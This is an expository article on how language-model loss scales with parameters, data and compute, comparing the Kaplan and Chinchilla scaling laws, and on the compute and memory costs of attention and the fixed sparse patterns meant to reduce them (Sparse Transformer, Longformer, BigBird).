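# Sparse Attention and the Scaling of Transformers on Web-Scale Text: What the Evidence Shows for Continued Gains

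## Transformers, web text and why more scale was expected to help

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Since about 2019, many researchers have expected transformers to keep improving as developers make them larger, train them on more text from the web, and skip unnecessary computation. Much of the skipping happens in attention, where a transformer compares the pieces of a text with one another. Sparse attention makes only some of those comparisons.

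### Tokens and pretraining

The pieces, called tokens, are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Developers usually build the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the two neighbours that occur together most often in a sample of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to the reconstruction in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026). OpenAI reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for its later gpt-oss models. In the web text that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, words averaged 1.4 tokens and tokens averaged 4.3 characters.

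A model that predicts one token at a time also gives a probability to a whole text, because the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}; \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets these numbers. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure. The developer starts with random parameters, runs the model on a sequence of real text, and computes how poorly it predicted each token. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how to change every parameter slightly so that the real text becomes more probable. The developer repeats this over a very large body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains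 the correct next token for each prediction.

Pretraining produces a base model, which developers train further before release on examples of good answers and by rewarding successful outputs. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining puts the knowledge into the model and later training lets the model access it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, similarly regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the results of training a predictor on a very large corpus. If they are right, a limit on pretraining would eventually limit what later training and these other techniques can achieve.

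### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned for that token during training, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses vectors of 12,288 numbers. The two main parts of each layer are attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

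In attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors, the token's query, key and value. To update a token, the layer takes its query and computes the dot product with the key of every token up to and including that one. This gives one score per token. The layer divides the scores by the square root of the key length, $d_k$, because very large scores would make training stall. A function called softmax then turns them into weights: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula of Vaswani and colleagues is

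$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The layer sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. Otherwise the model could use the token it is supposed to predict. The layer also runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, so different heads can pick up different relations in the text. The original transformer used 8 heads per layer and GPT-3 used 96.

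Dense attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. To handle very long sequences, Vaswani and colleagues suggested restricting attention to a neighbourhood around each position, and left the idea for later work.

The feed-forward layer multiplies a token's vector by a matrix that makes it longer, usually four times as long, sets the negative numbers to zero (or applies a smoother function with a similar effect), and multiplies by a second matrix that returns the vector to its original length. This part of the transformer has most of the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues count about 4*d*² parameters in attention and 8*d*² in the feed-forward part of a standard layer with vectors of length *d*. GPT-3 has 96 layers and vectors of length 12,288, which gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion parameters, nearly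 the whole model.

After the last layer, one more matrix and one more softmax convert the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

### Loss and perplexity

One number tracks how good these probabilities are. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

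Take the sentence "The kettle is boiling", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model gave the four words these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| kettle | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| boiling | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The logs add up to 8.294, so the loss is 8.294 / 4, or about 2.07 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss, here 7.95. A model that gave every token a probability of one in 7.95 would have the same loss, so people sometimes describe perplexity as the number of options a model is in effect choosing among. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-3's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8.

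Because the loss is logarithmic, tokens to which the model gave a low probability add the most to it. If a better model raised the probability of "kettle" from 0.02 to 0.08, the loss would drop to 1.73 and the perplexity to 5.6. Raising the probability of "is" all the way to 1 would only lower the loss to 1.90.

Losses per token are comparable only between models that split text into the same tokens. For other comparisons, researchers use bits per byte, which is the total loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the number of bytes in the raw text. It also measures how far the model could compress the text. Greene measured it for three Qwen3 models on news articles from 2026, published about a year after the models' release. The model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.80 bits per byte, the one with 4 billion 0.66, and the one with 14 billion 0.60, while gzip, an ordinary compression program,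 scored 3.03. The larger models did better, but each doubling in size reduced bits per byte by less between the second and third models than between the first and second.

### From the Sparse Transformer to GPT-3

In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, Child, Gray and colleagues (2019) made the case for sparse attention by training models in which each position attends to a fixed subset of the earlier ones. In one test, they used a context of 12,288 bytes on Enwik8, the first hundred million bytes of a copy of Wikipedia. Dense attention reached 1.00 bits per byte, where lower is better. The better of two sparse patterns reached 0.99 and took 42 percent as long as dense attention per training step. They concluded that their method saved computation "without sacrificing performance", and suspected that sparsity might help the model learn.

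In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported training transformers of many sizes on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They found that loss fell smoothly as parameters, data and computation grew. They expected larger models to perform better than existing ones, and named sparsity as a possible way to train large networks faster.

GPT-3 combined all of this in one model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight transformers, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model that used all its weights for every token. The transformers' layers alternated between dense attention and locally banded sparse attention, in which a token attends only to a band of nearby positions. Their context length, the number of tokens they could take into account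 at once, was 2,048.

The text came mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Brown and colleagues took 41 monthly crawls from 2016 to 2019, kept the documents that resembled high-quality reference texts, and removed near-duplicates. This cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, about 410 billion tokens. They added an expanded collection of pages linked from Reddit, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia, and sampled the more trusted sources at a higher rate. In 300 billion tokens of training, the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and through less than half of the filtered crawl.

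GPT-3 drew attention because, given a description of a task and a few examples in its input, it could often perform the task with no change to its parameters. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, earlier researchers had seen a gain of only 1.5 percentage points from a doubling of model size, and had argued against relying on further increases in size. With examples in its input, GPT-3 scored 86.4 percent, compared with a previous best of 68.0 percent.

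GPT-3 is weak evidence for sparse attention. All eight models used the alternating pattern, so the results cannot separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of size. The pattern also saved very little computation. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* points out that the model still has to compute keys and values for every token, and *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) calls the savings negligible above 100 billion parameters, where the feed-forward layers take most of the computation. The 2022 paper used dense attention throughout.

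### Five claims in one expectation

The expectation that came from these papers combines five claims that need different evidence. Some can be false while others are true. For example, a sparse model could use less compute but predict worse, or a model could predict better without becoming more useful.

1. Loss keeps falling as parameters, training tokens and compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training) increase. Kaplan and colleagues had measured this on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues followed the trend over a further hundredfold increase in compute and saw at most a slight departure from it.

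2. Sparsity cuts cost without losing quality. In 2019 the evidence on text came from a model of 95 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size. The claim extends to sparse weights, where only part of the model runs for each token.

3. Developers can get enough text. Brown and colleagues put Common Crawl at nearly a trillion words, sufficient to train their largest models without using any sequence twice. Filtering left much less than that, and demand has since grown: OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens, several times GPT-3's entire filtered crawl.

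4. Lower loss brings greater ability. Kaplan and colleagues left this open and called for research on it. Brown and colleagues answered that lower loss led to consistent gains across a broad range of language tasks, but their own results were uneven. GPT-3 answered 71.2 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and did little better than chance on ANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. They also noted that the loss counts every token equally, however little it matters, and judged that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits".

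5. The fitted curves hold beyond the range in which researchers measured them. They cannot hold forever. Kaplan and colleagues observed that the trends must level off at some point, because natural language is partly unpredictable even to a perfect model, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can change from one regime to another. Loss can also fall faster than an old trend would suggest. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although they plot it against release dates and not against compute.

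## How prediction error falls with parameters, data and compute

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its parameters, its training tokens or its training compute. Developers want such a formula because they can usually afford only one run at full size and have to choose its settings beforehand. They train a series of small models, record the final loss of each, and fit a curve. For compute, the curve usually has the form

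$$L(C) = L_\infty + \frac{K}{C^{\gamma}}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. $K$ sets the height of the curve above that floor, and the exponent $\gamma$ determines how quickly the curve falls. Developers forecast the loss of a planned run by putting its compute budget into the formula. To check the method, they can leave some of the larger pilot runs out of the fit and see how close the curve comes to them. Even a curve that passes this check becomes less reliable the further the planned run lies beyond the largest pilot, because any error in the exponent has a larger effect (*Foundations of the Scaling Law*, 2026).

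### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary and the positions, because the trends looked cleaner without them. When only one factor limited the model, they found these relations:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

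N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the compute in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each). The formula for N applies when text is ample and training continues until the loss stops improving. The formula for D applies when the model is large, and the formula for C when the developer has chosen the best model size for that amount of compute. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent, doubling the tokens by about 6 percent, and doubling the compute by about 3 percent. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning.

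The network's shape mattered much less than its size. A model with 6 layers and vectors of 4,288 numbers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers and vectors of 1,600. Loss was slightly higher on books and Wikipedia than on the web text the models were trained on, but it fell about as steadily.

None of the three formulas has a floor on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that the formulas would contradict each other well before the loss approached zero. Their most efficient use of compute added so little text as compute grew that L(C) would eventually fall below L(D), the lowest loss possible with that much text. They estimated that this would happen at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though the scale could be off by about a factor of ten. They conjectured that 1.7 might be close to the irreducible loss of the text.

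"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that the best model size grew with compute, $C$, as $C^{0.73}$, and the number of training tokens only as $C^{0.27}$. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data," and this advice soon influenced developers. Over the next two years they built models of up to 530 billion parameters, but trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

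### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best model size in three ways.

One method took each model size, trained it for four different lengths of time, and recorded which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size within each. If the model is too small, it lacks capacity, and if it is too large, the budget runs out before it has seen enough text. The losses therefore form a valley, and the researchers fitted a parabola to find its lowest point. The remaining method fitted one formula to all the final losses:

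$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the irreducible loss, the error of an ideal predictor on this text. The term with N is the extra error from having only N parameters, however good the training. The term with D is the extra error from stopping after D tokens. The researchers chose this form partly on theoretical grounds, but they obtained all five numbers by fitting. A later refit of the same data gave 1.82 for E.

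### Dividing a compute budget

The formula also gives the best division of a budget between parameters and tokens, once compute is written in terms of both. For each token, a transformer uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as many. Training therefore costs about 6N operations per token, or

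$$C = 6ND$$

This estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which are a small part of the total unless the context is much longer than the model's vectors.

With C fixed, choosing N also fixes D, because D = C/6N. Substituting this into the loss formula leaves N as the only unknown:

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

At the lowest point of this curve, the derivative with respect to N is zero:

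$$-\alpha A N^{-\alpha - 1} + \beta B \left(\frac{6}{C}\right)^{\beta} N^{\beta - 1} = 0$$

Multiplying by N and replacing C/6N with D again gives a simple condition:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best split, the parameter term times its exponent equals the data term times its exponent. Solving for N and D gives

$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha + \beta}} \qquad D_{opt} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}} \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha + \beta}}$$

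With the fitted exponents, the best model size grows with compute as $C^{0.46}$ and the number of tokens as $C^{0.54}$. Of the two other methods, one gave an exponent of 0.50 for both, and the other gave 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens in roughly equal proportion.

Counterintuitively, a large exponent for data favours larger models, because a loss term that falls quickly needs less of the compute budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out the same apparent contradiction in the 2020 scaling laws, where loss falls faster with data than with parameters, yet most of the compute should go to parameters.

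Substituting the best N and D into the formula gives loss as a function of compute alone. The part above E falls as $C^{-\gamma}$, with γ = αβ/(α + β), or about 0.155. The table applies the formula to DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher and to Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusion. It uses the less rounded constants α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849 and E = 1.693, listed in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024).

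| | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.920 |
| Best split of Chinchilla's compute | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.102 | 0.122 | 1.917 |
| Best split of ten times that compute | 116 billion | 8.4 trillion | 0.072 | 0.085 | 1.850 |

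According to the formula, four fifths of Gopher's avoidable error came from training on too little text. Even a model of unlimited size could not reach a loss below 1.84 on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. Loss also changes very little with model size near the optimum. The formula's optimal model for Chinchilla's compute budget is much smaller than Chinchilla, but its predicted loss is only 0.003 lower.

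Ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by 0.07, or slightly less than 4 percent, and the perplexity from 6.8 to 6.4. This would remove about 30 percent of the error above the floor. Another tenfold increase would again remove about 30 percent of what was left, but this would lower the loss by only 0.05.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods gave estimates of 40 to 70 billion parameters for the best model size at Gopher's compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end for Chinchilla and trained it on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher. The two models took about the same compute to train.

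Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts from different sources. On the Common Crawl part, its loss was 0.667 bits per byte, 3.5 percent lower than Gopher's 0.691. The formula gives a reduction of 2.4 percent on the two models' training text. Chinchilla also scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher, and did worse in only four subjects.

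Some of this improvement may not come from the new split. Chinchilla used a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, and in smaller tests this change alone improved the loss. It was also trained on more than four times as much text, which was therefore more likely to include some of the test material. A smaller experiment, at 10²¹ FLOP, had fewer such differences. It compared a model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size the Chinchilla researchers recommended, with one of 4.7 billion, close to the size implied by the 2020 laws. Both used the same batch size and learning rate, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

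### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference mainly on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters and is usually lowered gradually during training. The 2020 researchers had used one long schedule for all models and recorded losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the trend bends slightly at larger scales.

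Two papers from 2024 tested these explanations. Pearce and Song focused on the vocabulary parameters, which the 2020 study had left out. These hardly matter in a large model, but they make up half of the total in a model with around ten million other parameters. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial losses for models in the size range of the 2020 study, then counted parameters as that study had. The exponent for the best model size was 0.74 with the constants in the table and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to the 0.73 of Kaplan and colleagues. Pearce and Song also trained five very small models of up to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 with the vocabulary left out. Changing the learning-rate schedule made much less difference.

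In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues ran a much larger test, with over 900 training runs and models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They started with the 2020 study's settings and corrected them one at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each change, on two collections of web text. The 2020 study found an exponent of 0.88 before adjusting for batch size, the amount of text the model processes per update.

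| Settings | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Batch size and optimiser tuned, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Leaving out the last layer, which produces the token probabilities, understated compute by about 10 percent in the larger models and about 90 percent in the smallest. The warm-up, when the learning rate rises to its full value at the start of training, lasted 1.57 billion tokens in 2020, more than the smallest models should have been trained on in total. The batches were also too large for small models, which received only a few hundred updates.

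With all the corrections, the best number of tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb stayed between 14 and 16 at every compute budget tested, whereas it had ranged from 8 to 1,536 with the 2020 settings.

The two papers differ on how much of the gap parameter counting explains, partly because Pearce and Song set out to recover the adjusted 0.73 rather than the original 0.88. The larger experiment is the stronger evidence here because it changed real training runs at roughly the scale of the 2020 study. Both papers reject the learning-rate schedule as the main cause and agree that the 2020 study's errors came mostly from its small models, where a distortion tilts the whole fitted line. Small models can still be useful for such studies, since *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws hold even at a few million parameters if researchers tune the training rigorously, though it advises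 care in extending them.

### Lower curves and steeper curves

Suppose a new training method reaches every loss above the floor with a tenth of the compute. On logarithmic axes, its curve is the old curve shifted left, and only the constant K in the formula changes. Researchers call this a tenfold gain in effective compute, which is the compute the older method would need for the same result.

A method with a larger exponent has a steeper curve, so its advantage grows with compute. Suppose two methods perform equally well at some budget, but one has an exponent of 0.17 and the other 0.155. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the second method needs about twice as much compute as the first to reach the same error, and after a millionfold increase, about four times as much. This small difference in exponent would eventually matter more than a tenfold saving in compute, but only after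 budgets had grown far more than a millionfold, and only if the curves continued that far.

Measuring a change at only one scale cannot show whether it will help more or less as compute grows. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warm-up and better tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats in the smallest runs but hardly at all in the largest. Someone who tested these changes only on small models would have overestimated their benefit for large ones. Learning-rate decay, by contrast, helped more as compute grew and appeared to make the curve of loss against compute steeper.

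Exponents from different studies are also hard to compare. The 2020 exponent for compute, 0.050, looks much worse than Chinchilla's 0.155 partly because it describes the whole loss, while Chinchilla's describes only the part above the floor. When Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to calculate losses for only the small models of 2020 and fitted a curve without a floor, the exponent fell to about 0.066. Most of the apparent difference therefore came from how the researchers measured and fitted the curves.

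*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) separates the initial gap in a model's performance on two kinds of text from the difference in how fast it improves on them. In models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, more compute had uneven effects across areas of knowledge. A law that accurately predicts average loss can therefore be a poor guide to performance on a single subject.

The AI company Magic recently claimed in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that its models matched four open base models with 15 to 127 times less compute. Magic fitted its curve to runs from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP and measured bits per byte on reasoning about mathematics problems. If the result holds for other text, the gain is much larger than a developer would get from ten times the compute. But the graph has only one point for each competing model, so it shows the saving at that point and not the slope of that model's curve.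 Some of the advantage could also come from training on more mathematics.

### Training beyond the compute-optimal point

The compute-optimal split between parameters and data minimises loss for a given amount of training compute. It does not include the compute needed to run the trained model, which is about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. A developer who expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model on more text.

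For example, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss. With the refitted constants, which are less favourable to small models than the original ones, it would need 3.6 trillion training tokens, or about 100 per parameter. Training it would take 30 percent more compute than training Chinchilla, but running it would take half as much per token. These savings would offset the extra training compute once the model had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens after training. With the original constants, the smaller model would take less compute both to train and to run, though the training difference would be slight.

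Kaplan and colleagues had already mentioned this reason for choosing a smaller model, and estimated that one with 0.6 times the optimal number of parameters needs only about 20 percent more training compute. In 2024, Porian and colleagues described training beyond the optimum as increasingly common, citing Meta's Llama models and Mistral 7B. Training can therefore be useful beyond the 20 tokens per parameter that people often take from Chinchilla. But it requires more text for a model of a given size, and a developer may not have enough without repeating some of it.

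### Forecasts of larger runs

*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used 245 of the training runs from Hoffmann and colleagues' study to test how well small runs predict larger ones. It fitted a power law to the 221 models with up to 4 billion parameters. On 23 of the 24 larger models, the power law's predictions of the loss were off by 1.34 percent on average, which near Chinchilla's scale corresponds to roughly a doubling of compute. A formula that allowed the curve to bend reduced the error to 0.79 percent. The results of the larger runs were already available, so this was a test in hindsight.

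Marin, an open project for training language models, published a forecast of a large model's final loss before training it with 10²³ FLOP. The forecast used a law fitted to small models and was accurate to within 0.2 percent, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of its smaller models. The forecast took 300 times less compute than the large run. The large model had 25 billion parameters and 628 billion training tokens, or about 25 tokens per parameter, according to Marin's *About Delphi*. By the Chinchilla formula, a 0.2 percent error in loss at this scale corresponds to a difference of about a tenth in compute, so the forecast was accurate enough to be useful in planning.

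Conditions were favourable for forecasting because Marin used the same architecture, text mixture and optimiser throughout, with a fixed rule for adjusting the learning rate as runs became longer. The result supports forecasting within one training recipe, but not after the recipe changes.

Marin also forecast a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the finished model's loss was lower than forecast. Both runs used about a sixth of Chinchilla's compute, so they test the method at a scale that developers had passed by 2022.

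## What attention costs and how fixed patterns reduce it

The usual estimate of training compute, 6N operations per token, leaves out the comparisons between tokens. Sparse attention reduces only those comparisons and the storage they require, so its possible benefit depends on how much of the total compute and storage they account for.

### Reading and writing a long text

A model first processes the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefilling. The number of comparisons in this phase grows with the square of the prompt's length. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. It compares each new token only once with each earlier token, but these comparisons require the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. The model keeps those keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them at every step.

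The cache grows by the same amount with each token. According to the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), one layer stores 2nhd numbers for n tokens, where h is the number of heads and d is the length of each head's key. In GPT-3, h times d is 12,288. With 96 layers and two bytes per number, the cache takes 4.7 megabytes per token, or 9.7 gigabytes for the full context of 2,048 tokens. If the same model had a context of 131,072 tokens, as gpt-oss does, its cache would take 618 gigabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for its parameters.

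Decoding also causes heavy memory traffic, because the chip must reload the whole cache for each new token. It performs only about one arithmetic operation per byte loaded, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this loading as the main bottleneck of decoding. NVIDIA's A100 chip has up to 80 gigabytes of memory and reads up to 2 terabytes per second. Eight A100s could just hold the 618-gigabyte cache, and would need about 39 milliseconds per token to read it. Serving several users together does not solve this, because the chip can load the parameters once for all of them but must load a separate cache for each.

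Developers can shrink the cache without skipping any comparisons. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. The larger gpt-oss model has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, according to *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026), so its cache is an eighth of the size it would otherwise be.

### Attention's share of the computation

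Kaplan and colleagues give a formula for the number of operations a transformer needs per token, which can be used to calculate attention's share. A standard model with L layers and vectors of length d has 12Ld² parameters. Each parameter requires two operations per token, so the parameters account for 24Ld² operations per token.

Now take the comparisons. In each layer, comparing a query with one key takes 2d operations over all heads together, and adding the matching value to the weighted sum takes another 2d. In a text of n tokens, the average token has about n/2 tokens before it, so its comparisons take 4d × n/2 = 2nd operations per layer, or 2Lnd in all. The ratio of comparisons to all other work is therefore

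$$\frac{2Lnd}{24Ld^2} = \frac{n}{12d}$$

The number of layers cancels out. Training roughly triples both kinds of work, so the ratio also holds there. For a model with GPT-3's vectors of 12,288 numbers, it gives:

| Context length | Comparisons relative to all other work | Share of total computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.014 | 1.4% |
| 131,072 | 0.89 | 47% |
| 1,048,576 | 7.1 | 88% |

Only half of GPT-3's layers were sparse, so sparsity reduced its computation by less than 1 percent. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026) measured the running time of each operation in GPT-2 and in a GPT-3 model about eight times as large, and likewise found that multiplications by the parameter matrices took almost all of the time.

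In the Sparse Transformer trained on Enwik8, the comparisons took twice as much computation as everything else, because the model had vectors of only 512 numbers and a context of 12,288 bytes. This is why a sparse pattern could cut the time per training step by more than half for that model but do almost nothing for GPT-3.

Many developers still pretrain mostly on fairly short contexts. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, gives a pretraining context of 8,192 tokens. At that length, the comparisons add 6 percent to the rest of the computation in a model of GPT-3's width, and 13 percent in one with vectors of 5,376 numbers. Sparse attention therefore saves little computation in pretraining at such lengths, and saves more on long documents and long answers. In DeepSeek-R1, dense attention took 91 percent of each layer's prefill time at 128,000 tokens, according to NVIDIA's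 *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026). This share is high partly because DeepSeek-R1 uses only a small part of its feed-forward weights for each token.

### The two patterns of the Sparse Transformer

Child and colleagues wanted each position to be able to reach every earlier one, directly or through a third position. In their strided pattern, one head attends to the previous *l* positions and another to every *l*-th position before the current one. With *l* close to the square root of the text's length n, each position requires about 2√n comparisons instead of up to n.

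Suppose that *l* is 128 and information at position 5,000 is relevant to position 10,000. Position 10,000 cannot attend to position 5,000 directly, because the distance between them is not a multiple of 128. But it can attend to position 5,008, which is 39 strides back, and position 5,008 can attend to position 5,000 as a near neighbour. The information reaches position 10,000 in two steps, provided that the representation at position 5,008 retains it.

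The strided pattern worked for images, where a stride equal to the width of a row leads to the pixel directly above. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, it reached 2.80 bits per byte, compared with 2.82 for dense attention. On Enwik8, which is Wikipedia text, it did much worse than dense attention, at 1.13 bits per byte compared with 1.00. In text, the position 128 bytes back has no particular connection with the current one, so it is a poor place to store information.

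The researchers therefore used another pattern, called fixed, for text. It divides the text into blocks of *l* positions. Each position attends to the earlier positions in its own block and to the last *c* positions of every earlier block, which can act as summaries. On Enwik8, with *l* = 128 and *c* = 32, a position at the end of the context attends to about 3,200 positions instead of 12,288. This pattern slightly outperformed dense attention.

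The patterns also differ in how much of the cache the model can discard. Under the fixed pattern, later blocks never read three quarters of the positions in a finished block, so the model can discard their keys and values. Under the strided pattern, every position is read by some later position, so the model has to keep all the keys and values. The strided pattern therefore reduces computation and memory traffic, but not the size of the cache.

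### Windows, global tokens and random links

A sliding window is a simpler pattern, in which each token attends only to its w nearest neighbours, or to the previous w tokens in a model that predicts the next one. The number of comparisons then grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the cache stops growing once the window is full. Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020), in *Longformer*, also tried windows with gaps, which cover more distance with the same number of comparisons. They found that windows should be wider in higher layers. A small model scored 1.21 bits per character when the windows grew from 32 positions in the bottom layer to 512 in the top one, compared with a worse score of 1.24 when they shrank in the same steps.

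For tasks such as answering questions about a document, they added global tokens, which can attend to every other token and which every other token can attend to. All the tokens of the question, for example, can be global. Information can then pass between any two tokens in at most two steps, but whatever passes through the global tokens has to fit into their few vectors.

Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Big Bird*, combined windows and global tokens with links to randomly chosen positions. With random links, a few jumps usually lead close to any position in a text. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, a model with dense attention scored 88.5 on texts of 512 tokens, compared with 76.4 for windows alone, 83.0 for random links alone, and 85.1 for both. The researchers concluded that they also needed global tokens.

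With all three, BigBird could read 4,096 tokens and scored 79.5 on TriviaQA, compared with 74.3 for RoBERTa, a dense model limited to 512 tokens. The comparison shows the value of a longer context but not how much the sparse pattern lowered the score, because there was no dense model that could read 4,096 tokens.

Zaheer and colleagues also proved that a transformer whose attention pattern includes a global token can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, though the proof does not show that training would find the right parameters. They also showed that some tasks are much harder without dense attention. One is to find, for each of n vectors, the vector in the list furthest from it. A single dense layer can do this because it compares all pairs. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a model that makes only about n comparisons per layer needs nearly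 n layers.

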